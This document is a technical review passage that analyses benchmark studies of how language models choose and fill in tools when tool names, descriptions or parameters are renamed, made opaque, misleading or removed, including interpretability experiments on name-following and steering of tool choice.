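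Zheng and colleagues changed the schemas in three ways. They renamed tools, made descriptions more abstract by removing phrases that directly match the request, or made the names and descriptions of neighboring tools more alike. Each change came in light, medium and heavy versions. Light renaming used a readable alias, medium renaming used a partly opaque identifier, and heavy renaming used a name that looks like a company's internal code.

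Average success was 97.9% in the clean condition, 93.0% with renamed tools and 92.7% with abstract descriptions. The average across all three interface changes was 91.8%, which implies about 90% for the third, making neighboring tools more alike. Interface changes lowered success the least of the four kinds of disruption that Zheng and colleagues studied. Altered user requests brought success down to 77.3%, faults while the tool was running to 68.8%, and corrupted or incomplete tool output to 45.5%.

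These averages understate the effect of opaque names. The clean figure of 97.9% includes runs that also tested how models handle a tool's output. The clean runs from the interface tests averaged 99.4% success, so accuracy dropped by 7.6 points instead of 6.1. The averages also include the light changes, which had almost no effect. The table gives the success rate in percent for all three interface changes combined.

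| Model | Clean | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average of the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 90.3 | 95.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100 | 100 | 94.4 | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 100 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97.9 | 90.3 | 81.9 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 98.6 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 88.9 |
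| GPT-5.4 mini | 100 | 100 | 84.0 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 99.4 | 99.5 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 91.8 |

The light level uses readable aliases, which still carry meaning, so its results are weak evidence of how well descriptions can replace names. If renaming at that level didn't lower scores, as the table suggests, then the 93.0% average for renamed tools implies about 90% for the two more opaque levels. By this estimate, opaque names lower these models' scores by roughly ten points on average, even with intact descriptions.

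GPT-5.4 mini was perfect with the original schemas but failed more than a quarter of the time under heavy changes. General ability does not explain the ranking on interface changes very well. DeepSeek V4 Flash handled them better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Pro scored higher across the whole benchmark, and GPT-5.4 mini came last on them but third overall.

Zheng and colleagues traced 89.1% of the interface failures to choosing the wrong tool. Opaque names and unclear descriptions seem to interfere with that choice, whereas the typos in RoTBench often only caused models to miscopy the tool's name.

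### What a readable alias restores

Zheng and colleagues then tried to repair the failures. On 30 requests with altered interfaces, adding an explicit alias next to each altered tool name raised GPT-5.4 mini's successes from 21 to 30. For comparison, they told the model to reason step by step about the arguments on 30 requests with altered wording, but it succeeded on 21, the same number as before.

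The change is unlikely to be chance, even though thirty requests is a small sample. Nine results changed, all from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all nine would go that way about once in 512 trials.

The experiment shows that the missing names caused the failures. Adding a readable alias beside an opaque name is less impressive as a repair, because it largely undoes the perturbation and the developer has to know what the tool does to write it. Still, many companies that can't rename an old function without breaking other software can add a few readable words to the schema.

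The aliases do not show whether GPT-5.4 mini ignored the descriptions or used them but the descriptions contained too little information. Some interface changes also made descriptions vaguer, and an alias supplies information that a vague description no longer contains. The right result for a developer is the same in both cases, but a model that ignores descriptions needs different training, while a vague description needs a rewrite.

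The main weakness of ToolRobustBench is its small scale. Every condition reuses the same 48 requests and 16 tools, so the thousands of recorded answers are not independent tests. Each task also requires only one tool call. Agents in practice often make several, so small losses in accuracy add up. If errors are independent and the agent can't recover from them, a 90% success rate per call gives a 59% chance of completing five calls correctly, compared with 97% at the clean rate of 99.4%.

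### When the documentation is missing too

The tools in these experiments all had a description, even if it was sometimes inadequate. Hallinan and colleagues removed more. They started with 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark whose tasks include fetching the current weather and computing the area of a polygon. They gave the functions generic names such as function_1 and tested three levels of documentation:

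- the generic name alone, with no description and no parameter information
- the generic name and the original description, but no parameter information
- the generic name and the parameter names, but no descriptions of any kind

GPT-5 scored zero at the second level, even though it could read exactly what each function does. The schema no longer listed any arguments, so the model repeatedly called the functions without them. The failure did not come from misreading the descriptions, which can identify the right tool without giving the model what it needs to use it.

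The third level was much easier. Hallinan and colleagues tried EasyTool, which rewrites existing documentation without running the tools, and GPT-5 reached 75% with it. EasyTool can't add facts that the schema lacks, so most of this success must come from the parameter names. If a user gives two lengths and asks for the area of a triangle, a function with the parameters `base` and `height` is easy to recognize, whatever its name.

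A test with meaningless names must therefore mask the parameters too, as Elder and colleagues and Lin and colleagues did. But when both are masked, a call may fail for reasons unrelated to the choice of tool.

### Learning a tool by trying it

A model can also run an undocumented function and see what happens. Hallinan and colleagues built ToolObserver around this idea. An agent attempts the task and records every call, result and error message. A second model, the editor, reads this record but never sees the correct answer. It writes better documentation, and the agent tries again. For the function tasks, this repeats until the editor has nothing to change, up to a limit of ten rounds.

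With the original descriptions but no parameter information, GPT-5 rose from zero to 86%, compared with 95% when it had the full documentation. With only the generic names, it reached 80%. Play2Prompt, an earlier method that experiments with each tool separately before the task begins, reached 44% and used 7.5 times as much text.

GPT-5 needed only three or four rounds on average, even when it started from generic names alone. These functions are well suited to experiments because a wrong call usually produces an error or a visibly wrong result. Choosing between functions was harder, and GPT-5 reached 64% on the tasks that offered several.

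The descriptions that worked did not closely resemble the originals. Hallinan and colleagues scored the new descriptions on how close they were in meaning to the originals, with higher scores meaning closer. When GPT-5 started from generic names, its descriptions scored 0.44 and Play2Prompt's scored 0.51, but GPT-5 solved far more tasks with its own descriptions than with Play2Prompt's. A few correct facts about the arguments may be more useful than a complete description.

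In *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), a model experiments with tools in a sandbox before it receives any task, choosing what to test and recording what the tools return. Ordinary documentation often omits what a tool returns, even though the next call may depend on it, for example when one tool returns an identifier that another requires. The model needs to run these tests only once for each set of tools. But a tool's response can depend on the state of the system, so a call that worked in the sandbox may fail later.

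Trial and error also requires the model to call tools whose purpose it doesn't know. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave Qwen models long-division problems and between 4 and 20 tools with single letters for names. One tool returned the answer immediately, and the others returned "no result". The models could also do the division themselves. Larger models tended to discover the useful tool less often than smaller ones did. They may have been less prone to test unlabeled tools on a problem they could attempt without them.

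Hallinan and colleagues also tested ToolObserver on tools whose behavior is harder to discover. In one chess test, the model chooses among four engines with identical interfaces. Each plays strongly in one phase of the game and makes random legal moves in the others. In a second chess test, the model chooses among three engines of different strengths. In the search tests, nine tools cover different parts of a document collection, and one version adds a tool that searches the whole collection. The table gives GPT-5's results in percent, with the function tasks for comparison.

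| Task and measure | At the start | After trial and error | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions without parameter information: tasks completed | 0 | 86 | 95 |
| Chess engines for different phases: best engine chosen | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess engines of different strengths: best engine chosen | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Nine search tools: right answers | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Nine search tools and a general one: right answers | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

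The weakest result is for engines of different strengths. With full documentation, GPT-5 chose the strongest engine every time. After trial and error, it did so in 29.1% of cases, less often than picking one of the three at random would have. Hallinan and colleagues point out that the second-best engine is often good enough to beat a weak opponent. GPT-5's playing rating did improve from 1572 to 1756, compared with 2341 with full documentation.

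A function's error message identifies the mistake at once, but a weak chess move may not matter until much later, after several other engines have also moved. The editor has to infer which choice was responsible, and it can be wrong. It correctly identified the middlegame engine as useful in middlegames, but it described the opening engine as best for positions where the player is already worse or few pieces remain, "especially endgames", even though that engine plays at random in endgames.

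## Names that point to the wrong tool

A misleading name gives a model wrong information about a tool, whereas a random string gives it none. Shuffled names reduced performance the most in RoTBench, and in the conflict test, the Laya network often followed them instead of a correct description. Khan and colleagues also compared the effect across kinds of questions and altered the network's internal computations to find out how a name affects the choice of tool.

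### Moving each name to the next description

Laya chooses labels and does not call tools. In one set of questions, it chooses which department should handle a message: billing, technical or other.

The conflict test paired each name with the next option's description, and the last name with the first description. The table shows this for the three departments, with descriptions made up for illustration.

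| Description | Original name | Name after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, invoices and refunds | billing | other |
| Faults in the product | technical | billing |
| Anything else | other | technical |

Suppose a customer complains about paying twice. The first description is the right one both before and after the swap. After the swap, a model that relies on descriptions will pick the option named "other", while a model that relies on names will pick "billing", whose description is about product faults.

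The version of Laya with ordinary further training followed the name on 58.8% of all questions, but the rate varied widely among the four sets of options.

| Options | Questions | Followed the name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three departments | 439 | 41.9 |
| Five kinds of hardware failure | 115 | 52.2 |
| Twelve topics | 270 | 72.6 |
| Positive, negative or neutral sentiment | 127 | 93.7 |

The number of options can't explain the spread, since the sets with the lowest and highest rates both have three. The wording of the names is a more likely reason. "Positive" is almost self-explanatory, so a description adds little, whereas "other" means nothing without the rest of the list. In the topic set, each description repeats the topic's name, so the right description still contained the right word after the swap, but Laya followed the displaced name on 72.6% of those questions.

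How the names were rearranged made little difference. On the topic and hardware questions, Laya followed the name 67.8% of the time with random rearrangements and 66.5% with the cyclic swap. The random seed used in training mattered more. Three further runs of the same training with different seeds gave overall rates as low as 47.8%, and none was above 58.8%.

Before any of this training, the released version of Laya followed the name on 52.7% of the questions. The further training raised its accuracy with the original names from 69.9% to 86.4%, but did not make it rely less on names. A developer who measured only that accuracy would have seen the improvement and missed the model's continued reliance on names.

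### Where the name enters the decision

Laya puts a marker in front of each option in its input. Its 28 layers then update the internal state of every word and marker, partly through attention, which brings in information from other positions. Laya reads each option's score from that option's marker, so a name can affect the score only if its information reaches a marker.

Khan and colleagues blocked particular routes to the markers and reran the test on a sample of 320 questions. The table shows the results of blocking each route in layers 14 to 17.

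| Route blocked | Names swapped: followed the name (%) | Original names: right option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 90.3 |
| From an option's name to its marker | 16.2 | 90.0 |
| From an option's description to its marker | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| From the question to the markers | 66.6 | 90.9 |
| From the text to the markers | 67.5 | 90.3 |

Blocking the route from the names removed most of the name-following and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Blocking the route from the descriptions had the opposite effect. The controls in the last two rows show that blocking attention in these layers does not by itself change the result.

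Laya could evidently use the descriptions, but the names usually outweighed them. On the hardware and sentiment questions, which were not used to choose the layers, Laya picked the right description 23.1% of the time after the swap. This rose to 77.5% with the names blocked in layers 14 to 17, and to 93.1% with the names blocked in every layer.

A second method restores internal states instead of blocking routes. Khan and colleagues ran each question twice, with the original names and with the swapped ones. They copied part of the network's state from the original run into the swapped run at one layer, and let the swapped run continue. Let *m* be the score of the option with the right description minus the score of its best competitor. The recovered share of the difference is

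restoration = (*m*_patched − *m*_swapped) / (*m*_original − *m*_swapped),

which is 0 if the copy changes nothing and 1 if it repairs the decision completely.

| State copied | After layer 12 | After layer 16 | After layer 20 | After layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

These figures are for the department and topic questions. Repairing the names works in early layers, before the wrong information has reached the markers, and repairing the markers works in late layers. Both methods therefore locate the transfer in the middle of the network. Copying the state of the descriptions restored nothing at any layer, so the information from the name does not reach the marker through the description.

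Khan and colleagues had predicted that Laya would read names in the first third of its layers. This was one of nine predictions that failed, out of twelve they had written down before the experiments. They also did not find a single component responsible for following names. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which bring in information in parallel, and disabling any one head changed the name-following rate by at most 8.8 points.

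Blocking names can also lower accuracy. On all 951 questions, the same block in layers 14 to 17 cut name-following from 58.8% to 14.5%. But when the questions had no descriptions, it lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%, because the names were the only way to tell the options apart.

Laya has 421 million parameters, far fewer than most tool-calling models. Its options have no parameter lists, and its input texts were short. The percentages and layer numbers therefore apply only to Laya. More generally, a model can score well on a clean list and process the descriptions, yet still choose by name.

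### Reading and steering the choice of a tool

A tool-calling model's internal state also contains information that can be used to predict its choice of tool. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal states of models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families just before the models wrote a tool's name. Each state is a long list of numbers, or vector. For each tool, the researchers averaged the vectors from two or three requests that needed it. They then predicted the tool for a new request by finding the average closest to the new vector.

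They could also change the choice. If *v*ₐ is the average for the tool the user needs and *v*ᵦ the average for another tool, they added a multiple of the difference to the current state *h*:

*h* → *h* + 0.7 (*v*ᵦ − *v*ₐ).

The method is linear because it uses only averages, differences and sums. With a list of 15 tools, there are 210 ways to steer from one tool to another. Eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote the full name of the target tool in 56% to 78% of these cases, compared with at most 1% without steering. Random changes of the same size produced the target in at most 3 of the 210 cases. With newly worded requests for real tools, steering made the eight models reach the target only 31% to 53% of the time.

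A steered call is usually wrong for the user, since the request still asks for the original tool. The experiment tests whether steering can control the choice of tool, but part of that control is only over how the name is spelled. A change to the last layer affects just the first piece of the name, so it can't move a model from `get_weather` to `get_news`, which begin the same way. In the middle layers, however, Wu and colleagues found that steering switched more calls than merely raising the score of the target's name. This held in all three models they examined closely, so a model must partly choose the tool before it starts to write.

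Two experiments suggest that this internal choice depends on both the tool's name and its function. When the researchers replaced all the names with synonyms, averages built with the old names still steered some calls to the new ones. At the middle layer they tested, this worked in 44 of 210 cases for Gemma 3 4B, 13 for Qwen 3 4B and 27 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 2, 1 and 4 for random changes. Averages rebuilt with the new names worked far more often, in 126, 132 and 60 cases.

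In the other experiment, Wu and colleagues shuffled the names among tools that had descriptions. On five of seven models, steering toward a function produced the name the shuffled list gave it, not its usual name. This suggests that those models had used the list to work out which name belonged to which function. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured which name steering produced, not how often an unsteered model chooses correctly.

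The main steering tests gave the models tool names and parameters but no descriptions. With short descriptions added, steering succeeded exactly as often as before on five of the eight larger models. Success fell from 97% to 90% on Gemma 3 4B, and rose from 93% to 97% on Qwen 3 4B and from 77% to 90% on Llama 3.1 8B. Each percentage comes from 30 cases, so these changes amount to two, one and four cases. The scoring for this comparison required only part of the target's name.

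The mixed result measures how easily steering changes a model's choice, which could become easier or harder when the model understands its tools better, so it doesn't show that descriptions are unimportant. Wu and colleagues tested the role of descriptions more directly by replacing the 15 names with labels from `tool_00` to `tool_14` and keeping the descriptions. Without steering, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B still chose correctly every time, while Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%.

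Being able to read a tool choice from a model's internal states is also weaker evidence than it seems. On a set of requests with ten similar tools each, the method identified the right tool from the three models' internal states 43% to 77% of the time. A separate text encoder that saw only the requests was right 75% of the time. Much of what the method detects may therefore be the topic of the request rather than a decision about the tools.

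### AgentRobustBench

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues released AgentRobustBench, first called RobustBench-TC, which tests misleading names in ordinary tool-calling tasks. It starts from 199 tasks that each need a single response. Of these, 74 come from API-Bank, 51 from ToolEyes, 32 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and 21 each from RoTBench and ToolAlpaca. The researchers applied each of 22 perturbations to every task it suited, producing 3,522 altered cases.

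| Group | Perturbations | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded or misspelled requests and descriptions | 4 | under 5 points |
| Additional tools, including duplicates | 6 | 10 to 20 points |
| Misleading or unhelpful metadata | 6 | about 40 points |
| Errors while the tool is running | 6 | about 30 points |

The researchers tested 21 models. Twenty have open weights and between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, including two that the researchers trained on altered schemas. The other is OpenAI's o4-mini. The models averaged 66.3% accuracy on the original tasks. All are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores may not hold for newer models.

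The benchmark's group names come from reinforcement learning. The "reward" group, which had the 40-point drop, covers changes to the metadata that distinguishes similar tools, namely their names, costs and response times. It is unrelated to the rewards a model earns in training.

### Two tools with the same name

In one API-Bank task, the user wants to add lunch with friends to a calendar. The candidate tools include `ModifyAlarm`, `GetUserToken` and `AddAgenda`, and the reference call uses `AddAgenda` with a token, a time, a place and the words "Lunch with friends". The perturbed version lists `AddAgenda` twice. Zhou and colleagues made five kinds of duplicate, each with different content in the second entry. A sixth perturbation adds related tools with different names.

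| Added tool | Can a model still identify the right one? | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same name, no description or parameters | Yes, only one entry has any content | 47.6 |
| Same name and description, no parameters | Yes, only one entry accepts the necessary arguments | 49.3 |
| Same name, no description, wrong parameters | Yes, from the description | 51.2 |
| Same name and description, wrong parameters | Only if the wrong parameters do not suit the request | 48.2 |
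| Same name, different description, wrong parameters | Yes, from the description | 50.3 |
| Related tools with different names and functions | Yes, from the names and descriptions | 57.7 |

The duplicates lowered average accuracy by 15 to 19 points, and the content of the second entry made little difference. Accuracy was not clearly lower in the hardest case to resolve, where both entries have the same name and description, than in the easiest.

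This is less odd than it looks, because both entries are named `AddAgenda` and a call doesn't show which one the model chose. The scorer can compare only the arguments, so a model passes if it fills in the right ones and fails if the extra entry leads it to omit or rename some. The test with duplicates therefore measures confusion about arguments more than the choice of a tool.

The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the clean score covers all 199 tasks while the duplicates exclude the 51 from ToolEyes and some others. The scores imply that each kind of duplicate covers between 125 and 133 tasks. If the average model solved every ToolEyes task, its clean accuracy on the other 148 would be about 55%, and the true drop would be closer to 5 points. If it solved half of the ToolEyes tasks, its clean accuracy on the rest would be 72%, and the drop would exceed 20 points.

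This may explain why MUA-RL-32B, an open model trained for tool use, scored higher when the duplicate repeated the right description (74.0%) than on the original tasks (68.3%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that distractors help the largest models tell tools apart. It is at least as likely that the tasks with duplicates were already easier for this model.

The sixth perturbation is a fairer comparison, because it appears, from its scores, to cover all 199 tasks. In one example, the user wants to find the type of a gene mutation, the correct tool is `mutation_type.find`, and the added tools include `mutation_type.annotate` and `mutation_type.predict_effect`. Adding related tools like these lowered average accuracy by 8.5 points.

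### `_Budget`, `_Fast` and abbreviated names

The metadata tests add a near copy of the right tool and usually add a preference to the request, such as "Please use a cost-effective option" or "Please use the quickest method". The descriptions mention costs or response times. In the design, the copy's name ends in `_Budget` or `_Fast`, so in the calendar task the model would choose between `AddAgenda_Budget` and `AddAgenda`, which is still the right answer.

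A model can identify the right tool if the descriptions show that `AddAgenda` is cheaper or faster. This fits the typical error that Zhou and colleagues describe, in which the model picks a tool with an efficient-sounding name even though its description lists a higher cost. But in their summary of the design, the right tool also has a misleading description, which would leave a model with no reliable cue. Their printed examples do not resolve this, because they omit the descriptions of the added tools and show the tool that should have a misleading suffix as `AddAgenda_1`.

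The results provide a better check, because a model that often succeeds must be getting the information from somewhere.

| Change to the metadata | Average of 21 models (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean condition) | 66.3 | 75.4 | 70.9 |
| Misleading suffix, cost | 31.6 | 34.3 | 60.8 |
| Misleading suffix, response time | 29.5 | 59.8 | 56.9 |
| Neutral suffix `_1`, cost | 41.1 | 63.7 | 54.9 |
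| Neutral suffix `_1`, response time | 39.9 | 60.8 | 57.8 |
| Abbreviated name, cost | 9.5 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| Abbreviated name, response time | 12.7 | 21.5 | 11.1 |

In the four tests with suffixes, a model that chose at random between the original tool and its copy, but did the rest of the task as well as usual, would score about half its clean accuracy. For o4-mini, that is 35%. It scored between 55% and 61%, so the right tool must be identifiable in many of these cases. The average model would score 33% by choosing at random, and it scored only 30% to 41%.

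The neutral suffix, `_1`, separates the effect of a misleading name from the effect of having a near copy. Average accuracy was about 10 points higher with `_1` than with the misleading suffixes. In the cost test, 18 of the 21 models did better with `_1`. In the response-time test, 20 did better and one scored the same. Misleading names therefore lower accuracy, but most of the drop remains with the neutral suffix.

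The suffix affects some models much more than others. In the cost test, Qwen3-32B scored 63.7% with a neutral suffix and 34.3% with a misleading one, even though it could evidently use the descriptions. In the response-time test, the misleading suffix lowered its score by only one point. For o4-mini, the misleading suffix made no consistent difference.

Abbreviated names produced by far the largest drops, 57 points in the cost version and 54 in the response-time version. The main problem here is the answer key. In one example, the user asks, "What is the capital of Brazil?" In the clean condition, the correct tool is `country_info.capital`. The perturbed version keeps this tool and adds `cou_info.cap`, but counts only the new tool as correct. The 3-billion-parameter model in the example called `country_info.capital` with the argument "Brazil" and scored zero.

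Zhou and colleagues attribute this error to name bias, because only the description identifies the abbreviated tool. But the user did not ask for a cheap or fast answer, and `country_info.capital` appears to do what the question requires, so nothing in the example gives a model a reason to prefer the abbreviated tool. The printed gene-mutation example has the same flaw. It leaves the request unchanged and keeps `mutation_type.find`, but makes `mut_type.find` the only correct answer.

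The low scores show that when a readable name and an abbreviated one both seem to fit, the models nearly always choose the readable one. That is sensible, and it would explain why even o4-mini scored about 10%. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues replaced the readable names with opaque ones, so the model had no better-named alternative.

The abbreviations, which account for 288 of the group's 696 cases, also inflate its overall drop in accuracy. Without them, average accuracy under misleading metadata is 35.5%, and the drop is 31 points instead of 41. The 31-point drop still compares different sets of tasks, because each suffix test covers only about half of the original 199. The 10-point gap between misleading and neutral suffixes is a better estimate of how much a misleading name lowers accuracy.

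### Does a larger model do better?

Zhou and colleagues compared three model families at different sizes and found that larger models did not reliably have smaller drops. The table gives accuracy instead of drops because drops can be misleading when a larger model starts from a higher clean score, as it often does.

| Model | Clean (%) | Additional tools (%) | Altered metadata (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
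| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 50.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 60.5 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 65.0 | 38.8 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 54.1 | 28.4 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 65.9 | 27.0 |
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 52.3 | 27.7 |
| MUA-RL-14B | 62.8 | 53.8 | 29.5 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 69.4 | 28.6 |

Larger models handle additional tools better in all three families. With altered metadata, only Qwen3-32B clearly improves on the smaller models in its family. LoopTool's drop grows from 43 points at 8 billion parameters to 51 at 32 billion, but most of that increase comes from the larger model's higher clean score.

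The abbreviation tests could hide an effect of size, since a better model has no obvious way to guess the altered answer, but leaving them out changes little. Without these tests, Qwen3-32B averages 55% and Qwen3-8B averages 35%, while the other two families stay between 37% and 40% at every size. LoopTool and MUA-RL both build on Qwen3, so the advantage of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 disappeared after their further training for tool use, and that training may matter more than size.

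### Is it a mistake to follow the name?

A conflict test counts the description as right because the tester set up the tools that way, but the model isn't told this. If nothing in a schema shows whether the name or the description is wrong, following the name is arguably a reasonable guess rather than a mistake.

Real software supports the objection. One of the bug reports that Zhou and colleagues cite is about `search_onestop_flight`, a tool in a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The tool's code returned flights with one stop, as its name indicated, but its description incorrectly mentioned direct flights.

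A short calculation shows what the better guess depends on. Suppose a share *a* of names and a share *b* of descriptions are wrong, that these errors are independent, and that a conflict arises when exactly one of the two is wrong. The probability that the name is the wrong one is then

*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)].

If 1% of names and 2% of descriptions are wrong, a model that follows the name when the two conflict will be right two times out of three. Whether to trust names depends on which kind of error is more common in the software a model will use, and neither Laya's synthetic questions nor AgentRobustBench measures that.

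Ordinary training did not teach Laya to favor descriptions either, because names and descriptions always agreed in its examples. Training with altered names reversed Laya's preference for names, so that preference is better understood as a default than as an inability to read descriptions.

The objection is weaker when other evidence favors the description. When only the names are swapped, as in the weather schema, the parameters still match the description. A tool that takes a pollutant as a parameter and is described as reporting pollution levels is unlikely to be a weather forecast, whatever its name. Specific information should also outweigh a vague hint. A description that lists a higher price is better evidence of cost than the word "Budget" in a name, so a model that chooses `AddAgenda_Budget` in that case has made a mistake.

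In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2023) gave language models Python code that begins by swapping two built-in functions, for example with `len, print = print, len`. After this line, `print` returns the length of a list and `len` displays text. Python's rules make the new meanings unambiguous, yet the models preferred code that used the functions in the ordinary way. In some model families, larger models preferred the wrong code even more strongly. A model can therefore follow a name's familiar meaning even when the code it was given explicitly redefines that name.

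A tester could address the objection for tool calling by stating in the prompt that the names are arbitrary and the descriptions are correct. If a model then switched to the descriptions, its earlier choices would have been sensible guesses, but if it kept following the names, it would have a habit that instructions do not override. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues included this condition.

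Their tests also give a model no credit for noticing the conflict. Laya must choose one of its options, and AgentRobustBench scores a reply without a tool call as a failure. In a real system, a model that found a forecast tool named `get_air_quality` could ask the user or report the mismatch to the developer, which may be better than trusting either cue.

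## Renamed parameters and reworded or missing descriptions

A model chooses a tool by picking one name from a list, but filling in a parameter takes more steps. The model has to find a value in the request, decide which field it belongs in, and write it in a form the tool accepts. It can fail at any of these steps even after choosing the right tool. In RoTBench, altered parameter names barely affected tool selection, but a wrong parameter name or value still makes a call unusable.

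### Familiar fields and unfamiliar formats

If a developer renames `city` to `location` in the weather tool, the model only has to copy the new name, because "Oslo" is the right value for both. A name that stays the same can cause more trouble if the expected format changes. Lin and colleagues give the example of `timeout`, a common parameter that limits how long a program waits. Two tools might define it differently (the descriptions here are made up for illustration):

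```json
"timeout": {"type": "integer", "description": "Time limit in seconds"}
"timeout": {"type": "string",  "description": "Time limit with its unit, such as 10s"}
```

A model that has mostly seen `timeout` as a whole number may write 10 for both tools, although the second requires the string "10s". The second call is then wrong, even though the model chose the right tool, field and length of time.

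Agents can make such errors even when they follow the description. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report about a tool for searching Loki, a system that stores software logs. The description of one time parameter gave "1h ago" as the default, so agents entered that. The calls failed because the program behind the tool accepted `-1h` but could not interpret "1h ago".

Other mistakes produce no error. Zhou and colleagues cite another bug report about a tool for querying NetBox, a database of network equipment. The description of one filter was misleading, and the tool returned every record instead of the filtered ones, without warning.

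### Removing one part of the schema at a time

In *TOOLSANDBOX* (August 2024), Lu, Holleis and colleagues at Apple tested how well models cope when one part of the schema is missing. The models are now old, but the design is still useful because it shows the effect of each part separately. The team wrote 34 tools for tasks such as sending messages, setting reminders and checking the weather. GPT-4o plays the user, and the tools change the settings and data of a simulated device.

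They altered the schemas in four ways:

- They gave each tool a less informative name, such as `messages_0` instead of `send_message`.
- They deleted the one-line description of the tool, such as "Send a message to a phone number."
- They deleted the descriptions of the parameters.
- They deleted the parameter types.

Each test combined one of these changes with three distractors, so the right baseline is the unaltered schema with three distractors. The table shows the results for the eight proprietary models.

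| Model | Unaltered | Less informative names | No tool descriptions | No parameter descriptions | No parameter types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 71.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.6 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 65.8 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 64.5 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.1 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 58.7 | 54.4 |
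| GPT-4 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 64.4 | 58.1 | 63.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.9 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 39.5 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Average | 61.7 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 59.5 | 60.8 |

Five open models scored between 21 and 33 in all these conditions. Some of them could not use a tool's output at all, so their scores are weak evidence about schemas.

The figures measure how closely each conversation matched the milestones Lu and colleagues listed for the task, not the percentage of tasks completed. If a user wants to send a message while mobile service is off, the model has to turn the service on, look up the contact, call `send_message` with the right arguments, and leave the right message in the database. A model that does only some of this earns partial credit. Some tasks also have forbidden actions that reduce the score for the task to zero, such as using a tool that requires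 the current time when the model has no way to find it.

On average, no deletion lowered scores by more than about two points, and less informative names did not lower them at all. Lu and colleagues emphasize that the effects varied by model. GPT-4o lost 5.7 points without tool descriptions, GPT-4 lost 4.4 without parameter descriptions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 8.7 without types.

Most of these differences could be chance. GPT-4 gained 7.2 points when the tool names became less informative, which is hard to explain as a real benefit. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.3 with no distractors, 63.2 with three and 67.0 with ten. The benchmark has 1,032 test cases, apparently 129 for each of eight conditions, so about five conversations can change a score by four points. Gemini's loss without types is the largest and the most likely to be real.

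The average losses may be small because the schemas give the same information in several places. Without its one-line description, the message tool still has the name `send_message`, a parameter described as "Phone number to send a message to", and a return value described as the identifier of the sent message. When the name becomes `messages_0`, the description supplies the missing verb. But when Hallinan and colleagues removed everything about the parameters at once, GPT-5 scored zero.

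### Recovering from an error message

ToolSandbox also lets models correct their mistakes. If a model enters text where a tool requires a number, the program rejects the call and returns an error message that includes the expected type. The model can then call the tool again with a number. Deleting the types therefore only withholds them until the first failed call.

The score doesn't penalize this extra step, since Lu and colleagues count turns separately. A model that needs two attempts can score as high as one that needs only one, provided it finishes within the turn limit. In RoTBench, the same mistake would count as a failure.

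A wrong value of the right type produces no such message. If a tool expects a time limit in milliseconds and a model enters 10 for ten seconds, the tool accepts the number and waits a hundredth of a second.

ToolSandbox may also hide some of the damage because it includes tasks that a model can't complete. Lu and colleagues withheld a required tool in 224 of the 1,032 test cases, and a model does well on these by not making up a call. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 on these cases, higher than any other model, but only 9.5 on tasks that require several calls. If a deletion makes a model call tools less often, the model's score could rise on the impossible tasks while falling on the others.

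### What changes when an interface drifts

Developers often revise tool schemas, though they rarely delete a whole description. In 2025, for example, the payments company Stripe renamed a parameter for settlement timing. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested three kinds of revision on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The test used 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, where the information needed for a call is spread across a conversation among several people.

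One condition added marketing text and outdated examples with old parameter names to the descriptions. Another renamed and reordered the parameters. A third added a distractor with an overlapping description. The last condition combined all of these changes.

| Change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) | Net loss out of 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 76.0 | 74.7 | 1.3 | 4 |
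| Parameters | 76.7 | 76.0 | 0.7 | 2 |
| One distractor | 75.7 | 71.0 | 4.7 | 14 |
| All combined | 76.3 | 71.3 | 5.0 | 15 |

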